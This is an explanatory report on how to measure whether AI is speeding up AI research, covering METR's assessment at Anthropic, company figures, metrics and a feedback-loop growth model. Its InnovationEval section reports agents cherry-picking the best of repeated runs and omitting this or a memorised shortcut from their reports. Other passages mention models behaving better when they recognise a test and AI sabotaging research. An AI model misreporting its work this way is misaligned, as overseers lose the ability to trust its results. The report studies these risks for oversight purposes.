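Testers can adapt the human uplift experiment to AI research by comparing people alone, AI alone and teams of both. They agree beforehand on rules for how the mixed teams will work. If AI alone does as well as the teams, people add little to that kind of work. If the teams do better, the reason depends on those rules. Human checking may have improved the output, or people and AI may simply have divided the tasks.

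Such trials give a better idea than a benchmark of what would happen if a company changed how it works. Their results should also change before research speeds up, though later than benchmark scores, because trials take longer to run. Recruiting experts is expensive. Chan and colleagues caution against comparing results over time, because this year's participants may be more skilled than last year's.

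METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget and people are cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's first attempt to calculate it, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

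METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised record. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while two older models made no real progress. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. This method includes the cost of experiments, which ordinary benchmarks leave out, and gives partial credit rather than pass or fail. Its main weakness is the human figure, which METR calls very uncertain. It also covers only one contest, where the goal never changes and software can measure every gain.

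### What the staff report

None of these tests shows whether a company's researchers use the model. The easiest way to find out is to survey them regularly, asking how many hours they think AI saves them on each kind of task, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Their answers can change early, because people notice changes in their own work before that work produces a new model.

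Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work can be wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

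That result is too old to be a guide to current tools. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer ones, but announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or didn't submit the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR believed that AI was by then speeding developers up, but couldn't reliably measure by how much. The problem will get worse if AI becomes more useful, because the developers who benefit most will be the least willing to take part in a study that requires them to work without it.

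Surveys can also understate the benefit of AI. As people get used to good tools, they expect more and may report a smaller benefit. Chan and colleagues add that once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. A survey could therefore show smaller gains in the most automated areas.

Even accurate answers would describe people's work, not the progress of AI. Anthropic staff told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The staff figure comes from informal polls and may be exaggerated, but both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

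OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. People may find it easier to judge a trade than a percentage speed-up, and a manager can compare the answer with what those resources cost. But the trade was hypothetical, and no team had to give up compute or staff.

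### What the company's records show

Software could replace some of the guesswork by recording how researchers spend their time. An AI system would sort the activity on each person's screen into categories, such as writing code, planning experiments or reviewing AI output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each category. A shift from writing code to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and a change in company priorities could produce a similar shift. Some staff would also object to the surveillance.

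Headcount, though it seems a simpler measure, could easily give false reassurance. A company that needs fewer researchers for the same work has presumably automated some of it. But before AI can do everything, it makes each researcher more productive, so companies may want to hire more of them. Headcount might rise until shortly before full automation and fall only afterwards. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how much performance varies between researchers. Salaries or compute budgets could serve as a rough measure of this. If the best users of AI pull far ahead of their colleagues, the tools may have become powerful even if headcount has not fallen.

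Permission lists record what AI systems may do without a person's approval, such as changing the code in a live product or starting a training run. Companies already have to make these decisions, so they would mainly need to write them down in a consistent form. A permission can come before the activity it allows, so the lists are one of the earlier signs in this group. However, the written rules may differ from practice, since a person who approves every request without reading it provides little oversight even if the list requires human approval.

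A separate survey would cover the most important decisions, such as which large training run to launch or how to divide compute between teams. For each one, the people responsible would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. This would show whether AI had begun to influence the direction of research, although staff who want to appear in charge might understate its role.

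Companies could also report how they divide their compute between training, experiments, AI agents for their own staff and services for customers. If the compute used by internal agents grows faster than the compute used to serve customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. Comparing the two matters because both grow when the company does. The comparison can mislead if customer demand collapses, or if a more efficient model lets the agents do the same work with fewer chips.

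### A worked example of capital share

Capital share follows the money. It is the percentage of a company's research and development spending that goes to compute instead of salaries and other costs:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

A hypothetical company spends $600 million on research compute in its first year, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else. The total is $1 billion, so its capital share is 60%. In the second year it spends $1.5 billion on compute, $350 million on staff and $150 million on other costs, which raises the total to $2 billion and the capital share to 75%.

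The share may have risen because AI agents took over work that the company would otherwise have hired people to do. But suppose that $800 million of the second year's compute spending went into a single large training run, of a kind the company hadn't attempted before. Without that run, compute would cost $700 million out of $1.2 billion, or 58%, so training a bigger model would account for the whole increase. Higher chip prices could also raise the share with no change in how anyone works. An outsider who saw only the two percentages couldn't tell these cases apart, but the division of compute described above would help.

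Capital share is among the easiest of the 14 metrics to calculate because companies already keep most of the necessary accounts. It is slow, though, because a company would probably publish it only after the quarter or year in which it spent the money.

### How fast results improve

Compute efficiency is the most direct of the 14 measures of progress. It tracks how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach the same result. Researchers count this computing in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips carry out.

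Two training runs can show that AI research is making progress, but a developer needs a third to show that it is speeding up. In an invented example, one model needs 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to score 60% on a fixed test, and a model trained a year later needs 2 × 10²⁵ to reach the same score, a fourfold gain in efficiency. If a third model, trained another year later, needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, efficiency has improved fourfold again and the pace is unchanged. If it needs only 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is tenfold and research has probably sped up.

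Efficiency is simple to calculate but can be expensive to measure, because a developer may have to train models it has no other use for. It also leaves out the best result anyone can achieve. For example, a 50% score could become cheaper to reach every year while the top score stayed at 75%.

The cause of a gain is also hard to identify, because some discoveries help large models much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A company that moved to larger training runs could therefore report a jump in efficiency without a new discovery.

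The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, measures results instead of cost. It combines scores from many benchmarks, using a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability. An AI model can thus get a score without taking every test, and new tests can replace those that have become too easy. Exponential progress in capability appears as a straight line on this scale, so the sign of acceleration is a steeper line, not just a higher score.

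*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language report on OpenAI's data, cites a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's version of the index and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's internal version. The higher second figure does not by itself show acceleration, because the periods overlap and the two versions may not include the same models or tests. A sound comparison would use one version of the index for both periods.

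Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both doubling times are close to METR's own estimates. This agreement is only limited support, because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested, and the index and the time horizon both rely on tasks that a computer can score.

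Like other measures of pace, the slope tends to confirm an acceleration only after it has begun. Outsiders may see it even later because they can score only released models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from public models alone could look like one jump followed by progress at the old pace. He thinks the faster trend at Anthropic became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

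OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and invited other companies to do the same. A developer can calculate perplexity during initial training, long before the model is ready for research tasks, and it doesn't rely on a fixed set of questions that models may eventually answer perfectly. But companies would need to use the same texts, and a small improvement doesn't show which new abilities come with it.

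### Why the indicators belong together

Four of the GovAI metrics mainly concern whether people can still catch AI's mistakes, which gets harder as the work to be checked accumulates faster, and not the speed of research itself. In one, testers tell an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and record how often the company's safeguards detect it. Another uses tests of a model's tendency to deceive or cheat, although a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A third counts real incidents in which AI undermined the company's work.

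The fourth is the defect rate, the proportion of AI-produced code and analysis that turns out to contain errors. The company records how thoroughly people checked each piece and when any errors were found. It has to compare work that received the same amount of checking, because closer checking alone reveals more errors.

Chan and colleagues find it especially worrying when AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the defect rate of its work rises. Either change could be harmless alone, since a company might reasonably give more influence to a system whose work keeps getting better, and a higher defect rate is manageable if people still make the important choices. When both happen, the company may launch an expensive training run based on a faulty analysis, and the resulting model may then help to choose the next run. If the ECI slope steepened at the same time, people would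 also have less time to find the fault.

Other combinations of indicators help identify the cause of an acceleration. If efficiency improves faster while training runs stay the same size, better research is a more likely explanation than more chips. Experts can still disagree about the cause even with several indicators. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

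A small rise in the share of research steps that AI automates can also produce a large speedup. Suppose a project has 100 steps of equal length, done one after another. If AI does 90 of them almost instantly and people do the other ten, the project takes about a tenth of its original time. If AI then takes over nine more, it takes about a hundredth. The automated share has risen only from 90% to 99%, but the work now goes about ten times as fast. Real projects also have to wait for compute, which would reduce the effect. Even so, a threshold set on the automated share alone could miss the most important change, so observers also need to know which steps people still do.

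### Who should track which metric

Chan and colleagues would leave most of the measuring to companies, which hold the data. They want companies to compare automation in safety research with automation in the rest of AI research, because dangerous abilities could otherwise develop faster than the means of controlling them. Benchmarks and staff surveys are the easiest ways to do this. Governments would develop confidential reporting systems, possibly with figures combined across the industry so that no company learns a competitor's plans. Independent organisations would make estimates from public sources and design tools that every company could use.

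The table gives the paper's ratings of how easily companies could collect each metric and how sensitive the information is. The advice on who should do what focuses on neglected areas and leaves out three of the metrics.

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | High | Low | Companies |
| Trials comparing AI, people and teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies |
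| Tests of safeguards against sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Not assigned |
| Tests for deception and cheating | High | Low to moderate | Not assigned |
| Compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Not assigned |
| Staff surveys | High | Low | Companies; independent groups design the questions |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Companies; governments in confidence; independent groups design the survey |
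| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies; independent groups build the software |
| Defects in AI's work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies |
| Incidents of AI undermining research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies; governments in confidence |
| Headcount and spread of performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies; independent groups from public data |
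| Division of compute | Moderate to high | High | Companies; governments in confidence; independent groups from public data |
| Capital share | High | Moderate | Companies; governments in confidence |
| Permissions given to AI | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies |

The public would probably get benchmark scores first, because they are easy to collect and companies like to advertise good ones. The division of compute and the role of AI in major decisions would reveal more about an ongoing acceleration, but the paper rates these two metrics as the most sensitive.

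## What has been measured inside the companies so far?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out whether the company's models were improving faster as a result. It concluded that they probably were, at about twice the earlier rate, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published report.

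### The companies' own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is "led" by Claude, its family of models. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, though people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models rated the work, so the figure could rise just because a newer model applies a looser definition of "led". It could also rise because staff ask Claude to run extra projects that nobody had time for before, even if people lead as many projects as they used to. Neither effect seems likely to explain such a large rise in six months, but both make the exact percentage hard to interpret.

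Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for this forecast. Staff presumably handed over the easiest work first, and the rest may take longer.

Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share will soon stop being informative because it can't exceed 100%, however much AI improves. The amount of code merged has no such limit, and in the second quarter of 2026 the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024.

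OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete, while people set the priorities. OpenAI based that judgment on its own measurements. More than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Its November figures count only successes without human help. By that measure, the agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

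The models may not have improved as much as that suggests, because staff chose the tasks and may have chosen different ones in October. Suppose agents always succeed at 75% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If a fifth of the tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If staff learn what the agents are good at and raise the routine share to 55%, the overall rate rises to 46%. Staff might instead have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, in which case the models improved by more than the figures show. OpenAI could measure the improvement by giving the March tasks to the October model.

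### What eight times as much code is worth

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also have to think, design experiments and discuss results. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated the effect with a standard economic formula called a Cobb–Douglas production function. If a researcher used to spend a fraction *β* of the working day on code, and AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* but helps with nothing else, total output grows by a factor of

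*U* = *M*^*β*

If coding took half the day and the amount of code grows eightfold, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate of the overall gain barely changed under a more general formula, which allows for the possibility that extra code is worth little without more of the other work. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move their time to other tasks. AI must then have made coding about 23 times faster for them to write so much code in the time left, and the hours it frees give an overall gain of 2.75 times. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly the whole day on it, so a roughly fourfold increase in coding speed would explain the extra code, and the overall gain is about 3.1 times.

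The quality of the new code matters more. Kwa estimates a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers who had some tasks where AI was allowed and some where it wasn't wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is padded to a similar extent, the gain falls to about 2. Some of the code may also have little value, such as a web page that a researcher builds mainly because it now takes ten minutes. Kwa thinks these effects together would have to be quite large to bring the gain below 2, and settles on about 2.5.

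To allow for compute, which research also needs, Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

change in research pace = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a researcher speed-up of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a speed-up of 3.5.

The same arithmetic gives a much smaller effect for a few months earlier. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's contributors merged 2.5 times as much code as in the baseline period. That implies a researcher speed-up of about 1.6 times and a research pace only 1.3 times as fast. These are rough estimates based on lines of code, and they don't show whether the models got better sooner.

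### METR's access

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read those models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published, but none had editorial control. METR looked at whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company, including what harm they could do, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. The report therefore contains little about the pace of research.

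In the same month, METR (2026) criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

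METR then examined that possibility. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

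METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers only one company. METR limits its main conclusion to progress on "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check.

### A trend that became almost twice as steep

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying this means Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

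METR's 95% confidence interval for this estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covers the statistical uncertainty in the two slopes. At the low end, Anthropic made as much progress in the last year as it previously made in 18 months, and at the high end, as much as it previously made in nearly three years. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would hardly be an acceleration. Overall, METR judges that the true figure is around 2 but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

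METR got a lower estimate, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The difference matters because a 40% increase in the pace would be far less alarming than a 90% increase.

The benchmarks can also distort the result. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of them, and METR acknowledges that AECI's focus on easily checked tasks may exaggerate general progress. Epoch AI gave the same caution about an acceleration it found in several capability measures in 2024.

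Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, which serves as the baseline, may have been unusually slow, and in that case a return to a normal rate would look like an acceleration. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have increased again recently and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Before this finding, METR's staff had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because discoveries get harder to make and progress depends heavily on compute. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project now accept the estimate of about 2, though some disagreement remains. The result deserves somewhat more trust because the staff did not expect it and so had less reason to look for it.

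### Did AI cause it?

The simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic began to increase its training compute faster. Compute was already growing steadily during the earlier trend, so growth at the same rate wouldn't explain the acceleration. METR had figures on training compute in many parts of Anthropic's work, and says it is confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's data.

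Even if METR is right about training compute, people rather than AI could have produced some of the speed-up. Anthropic may have hired more researchers, given them more compute for experiments or had a good idea. Epoch AI found that the acceleration of 2024 coincided with the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method can evidently make the trend steeper without automated researchers.

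METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's figures fit that view, since the trend changed in October 2025 but Claude was still leading less than 1% of the research four months later. If AI contributed to the early acceleration, it did so by assisting human researchers. A government waiting for the automation index to move would have noticed the change several months late.

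The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October came from Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. Greenblatt's formula suggests that if individual researchers really worked 12 times as fast with the same compute, the company's research would progress about 3.9 times as fast, which is well above METR's range. So either the staff exaggerated or the company depends on compute more than the formula assumes.

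The change in the answers over time may be more useful than the answers themselves. Kwa reports a median of 4 in a March 2026 survey, and The Indian Express reports that the October figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If people exaggerate by about the same factor each time, the increase still shows that the tools are getting more helpful. But no one has shown that Anthropic asked the same people the same questions each time, so the increase is only suggestive.

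METR also considered whether anything would stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the details of those bottlenecks, so outside economists can't examine one of the points where they could contribute most.

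### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could state its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether a finding depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

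As a result, the public has to rely on the AECI trend more than METR did in its own reasoning. METR warns that people will have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't assume that the missing pages would settle the matter. Those pages might strengthen the case or show how much room there was for disagreement.

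Some details of the process also affect how much to trust the result. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed both facts, as well as the more general problem that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions.

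Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

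McCandlish's argument has some merit, since a warning that helped competitors accelerate would partly defeat its own purpose. But it applies much better to publication than to private disclosure. An official bound by confidentiality could read the full report without showing competitors how to accelerate. Mowshowitz proposes that the US Congress subpoena the company for the full report, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

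### Why Anthropic still denied a doubling

In April 2026, Anthropic described its progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling in pace caused by AI, and said that the gains were mostly in engineering, with less effect on research judgment. In August, it told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, it still found no sustained doubling caused by AI.

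These statements can be consistent with METR's figure of 1.9 because the two measure different things. METR's figure covers the whole change in pace, from all causes. Anthropic counts only the part that AI caused, and only if it lasts. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. If progress is actually three times as fast, which METR wouldn't find surprising, the same calculation gives 2.6.

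Separating out AI's contribution helps a company tell whether the feedback loop described by Chan and colleagues has begun, but it is less useful to someone who has to prepare for the results. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold in two years and AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about five times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just have reached a factor of 2. Anyone waiting for an AI-caused doubling would get no warning until research was already going about five times as fast.

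Anthropic was also less certain than its August statement suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the risk report containing that statement differed from a private version, which METR was allowed to read. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

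KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Brinsa's account doesn't suggest that the published sentence misstated Anthropic's best estimate. But a reader of "not yet" would assume that Anthropic was safely below its own threshold, when the company thought it might already have crossed it. An official deciding whether to prepare would want to know about that doubt. METR's companion review examines whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

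### What agents do without researchers

Most of the acceleration at Anthropic seems to come from people using AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. But researchers at Anthropic told METR that they saw "signs of life" suggesting such contributions might come soon.

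Epoch AI tested this kind of independence with models that anyone can use. In its InnovationEval, an agent has to discover a new machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers have recently published. The agent thinks of an idea, writes the code, runs experiments and decides what to try next, all on its own. In the first version, it had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the results on 9 October.

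Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each started from a strong existing method and tried to improve on it. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from tricks outside the task. Correcting for both lowers the figure to 15%. Most of what remained seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

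Both agents wrote reports that made their work look better than it was. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which inflates results because scores vary by chance. If a method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above its true level, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as an attempt "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left its own out.

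If staff had to check every result from an agent that exaggerates its results, they would lose much of the time it was supposed to save. An automation index based on what agents say they have achieved could also rise even if little useful research had taken place.

Owen and Bye also tested models that already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention this in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In another test, they gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result, so carrying out research is difficult for them, as well as having ideas.

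InnovationEval covers one discovery in one area of training, and the agents might have done better on a different one. Their low score also doesn't contradict METR's result. A researcher who thinks of the idea, notices when a result is too good to be true and leaves the coding to AI may get much more done, even if the same AI achieves almost nothing alone. The test is probably most useful for showing when AI starts to take over the researcher's part of that work. Owen and Bye think recent models already do far better than those of a year earlier would have, and plan to repeat the test with other discoveries.

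### What released models showed

People outside Anthropic could see signs of an acceleration before METR's report, but these signs, including revenue growth, were ambiguous. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even without either company speeding up.

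Benchmark scores are more direct evidence of whether research has sped up, but the scores of released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos, the reading Mowshowitz describes. For example, a company's models might gain 10 points a year on an index until one scores eight points above the trend. If later models keep gaining 10 points a year from that higher level, the company had one unusually good result, but if they gain 20 points a year, its research has sped up. Only the later models can show which happened, and the company has them months before its customers do.

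Anthropic had used its own index to estimate an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because METR was able to include newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with METR's margin of error. The extra models mainly weakened the single-jump explanation, since the scores kept rising on the steeper line after Mythos.

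The Indian Express reports when Anthropic finished training three of these models, which METR knew only by codenames: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. By the time METR published, Model 2 had existed for at least three months. Government bodies that relied on product launches for their data would have missed all three.

Access to the same model wouldn't give outsiders quite the same view either. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users can. AISI's experience with token budgets suggests that extra compute does affect what users see a model do.

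METR's staff finished their work inside Anthropic on 29 October, so the 1.9 figure does not cover anything the company has trained since.

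## How much time would a warning leave?

If an official learns, as METR did at Anthropic, that a company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, there may be years to respond if the gains from AI soon fade, but only months if each gain brings the next one sooner. Chan and colleagues set out a simple growth model that shows what separates these cases and gives a rough idea of lead time.

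### A model of the feedback loop

The model tracks *A*, the quality of a company's AI software. If engineers find a way to run twice as many copies of the same system on the same chips, *A* has doubled. How fast *A* rises depends on the amount of research and on how hard new ideas are to find:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The left side is the rise in *A* per unit of time, *t*. *E* is research effort, measured as an effective number of researchers. The exponent *λ* (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, that percentage halves each time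 *A* doubles.

While people do the research, *E* grows only when the company hires. Chan and colleagues assume instead that AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many automated researchers, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting *kA* in place of *E* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the pace of progress:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

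Here *c* is another constant, equal to *k*^*λ*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is *r*, the returns to research effort. When *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and the pace rises as the software improves, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the harder problems. When *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays the same, and when *r* is below 1, it falls.

### From today's pace to ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39 and the exponent *λ* − *β* equal to 0.39. Each time *A* doubles, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software advances currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2. The pace reaches ten times the original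 after about 8.5 doublings (log₂10 divided by 0.39), or about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The paper doesn't calculate how much warning this would give. The lead times below are this reference's own arithmetic, from the same equation. Solving it for time shows that the pace is *m* times the initial one after about

*t* = 19 × (1 − 1/*m*) months

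The 19 months is the sum of all the doubling times, each shorter than the last: 4.5 / (1 − 0.76). At that point the equation gives infinite growth, which is impossible, so the last stretch of the curve is not very reliable, but the earlier part is more useful. The pace doubles after about 9.5 months, reaches five times the original after 15 and ten times after 17. An observer who waited for the doubling and then needed six months of data to confirm it would have less than two months left before the pace reached ten times the original.

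The model counts time from the day AI does all of the research. Anthropic's staff still direct most of theirs, so nobody can place today's measured speed-ups on this curve. It would therefore be a mistake to put METR's figure for Anthropic, 1.9, into the formula and conclude that nine months have gone and eight remain.

### How well researchers know *r*

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* by comparing growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency. It uses the number of papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) and language modelling as a stand-in for research effort. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% credible interval (the range judged 90% likely to contain the true value) runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the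 other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are also consistent with progress that fades.

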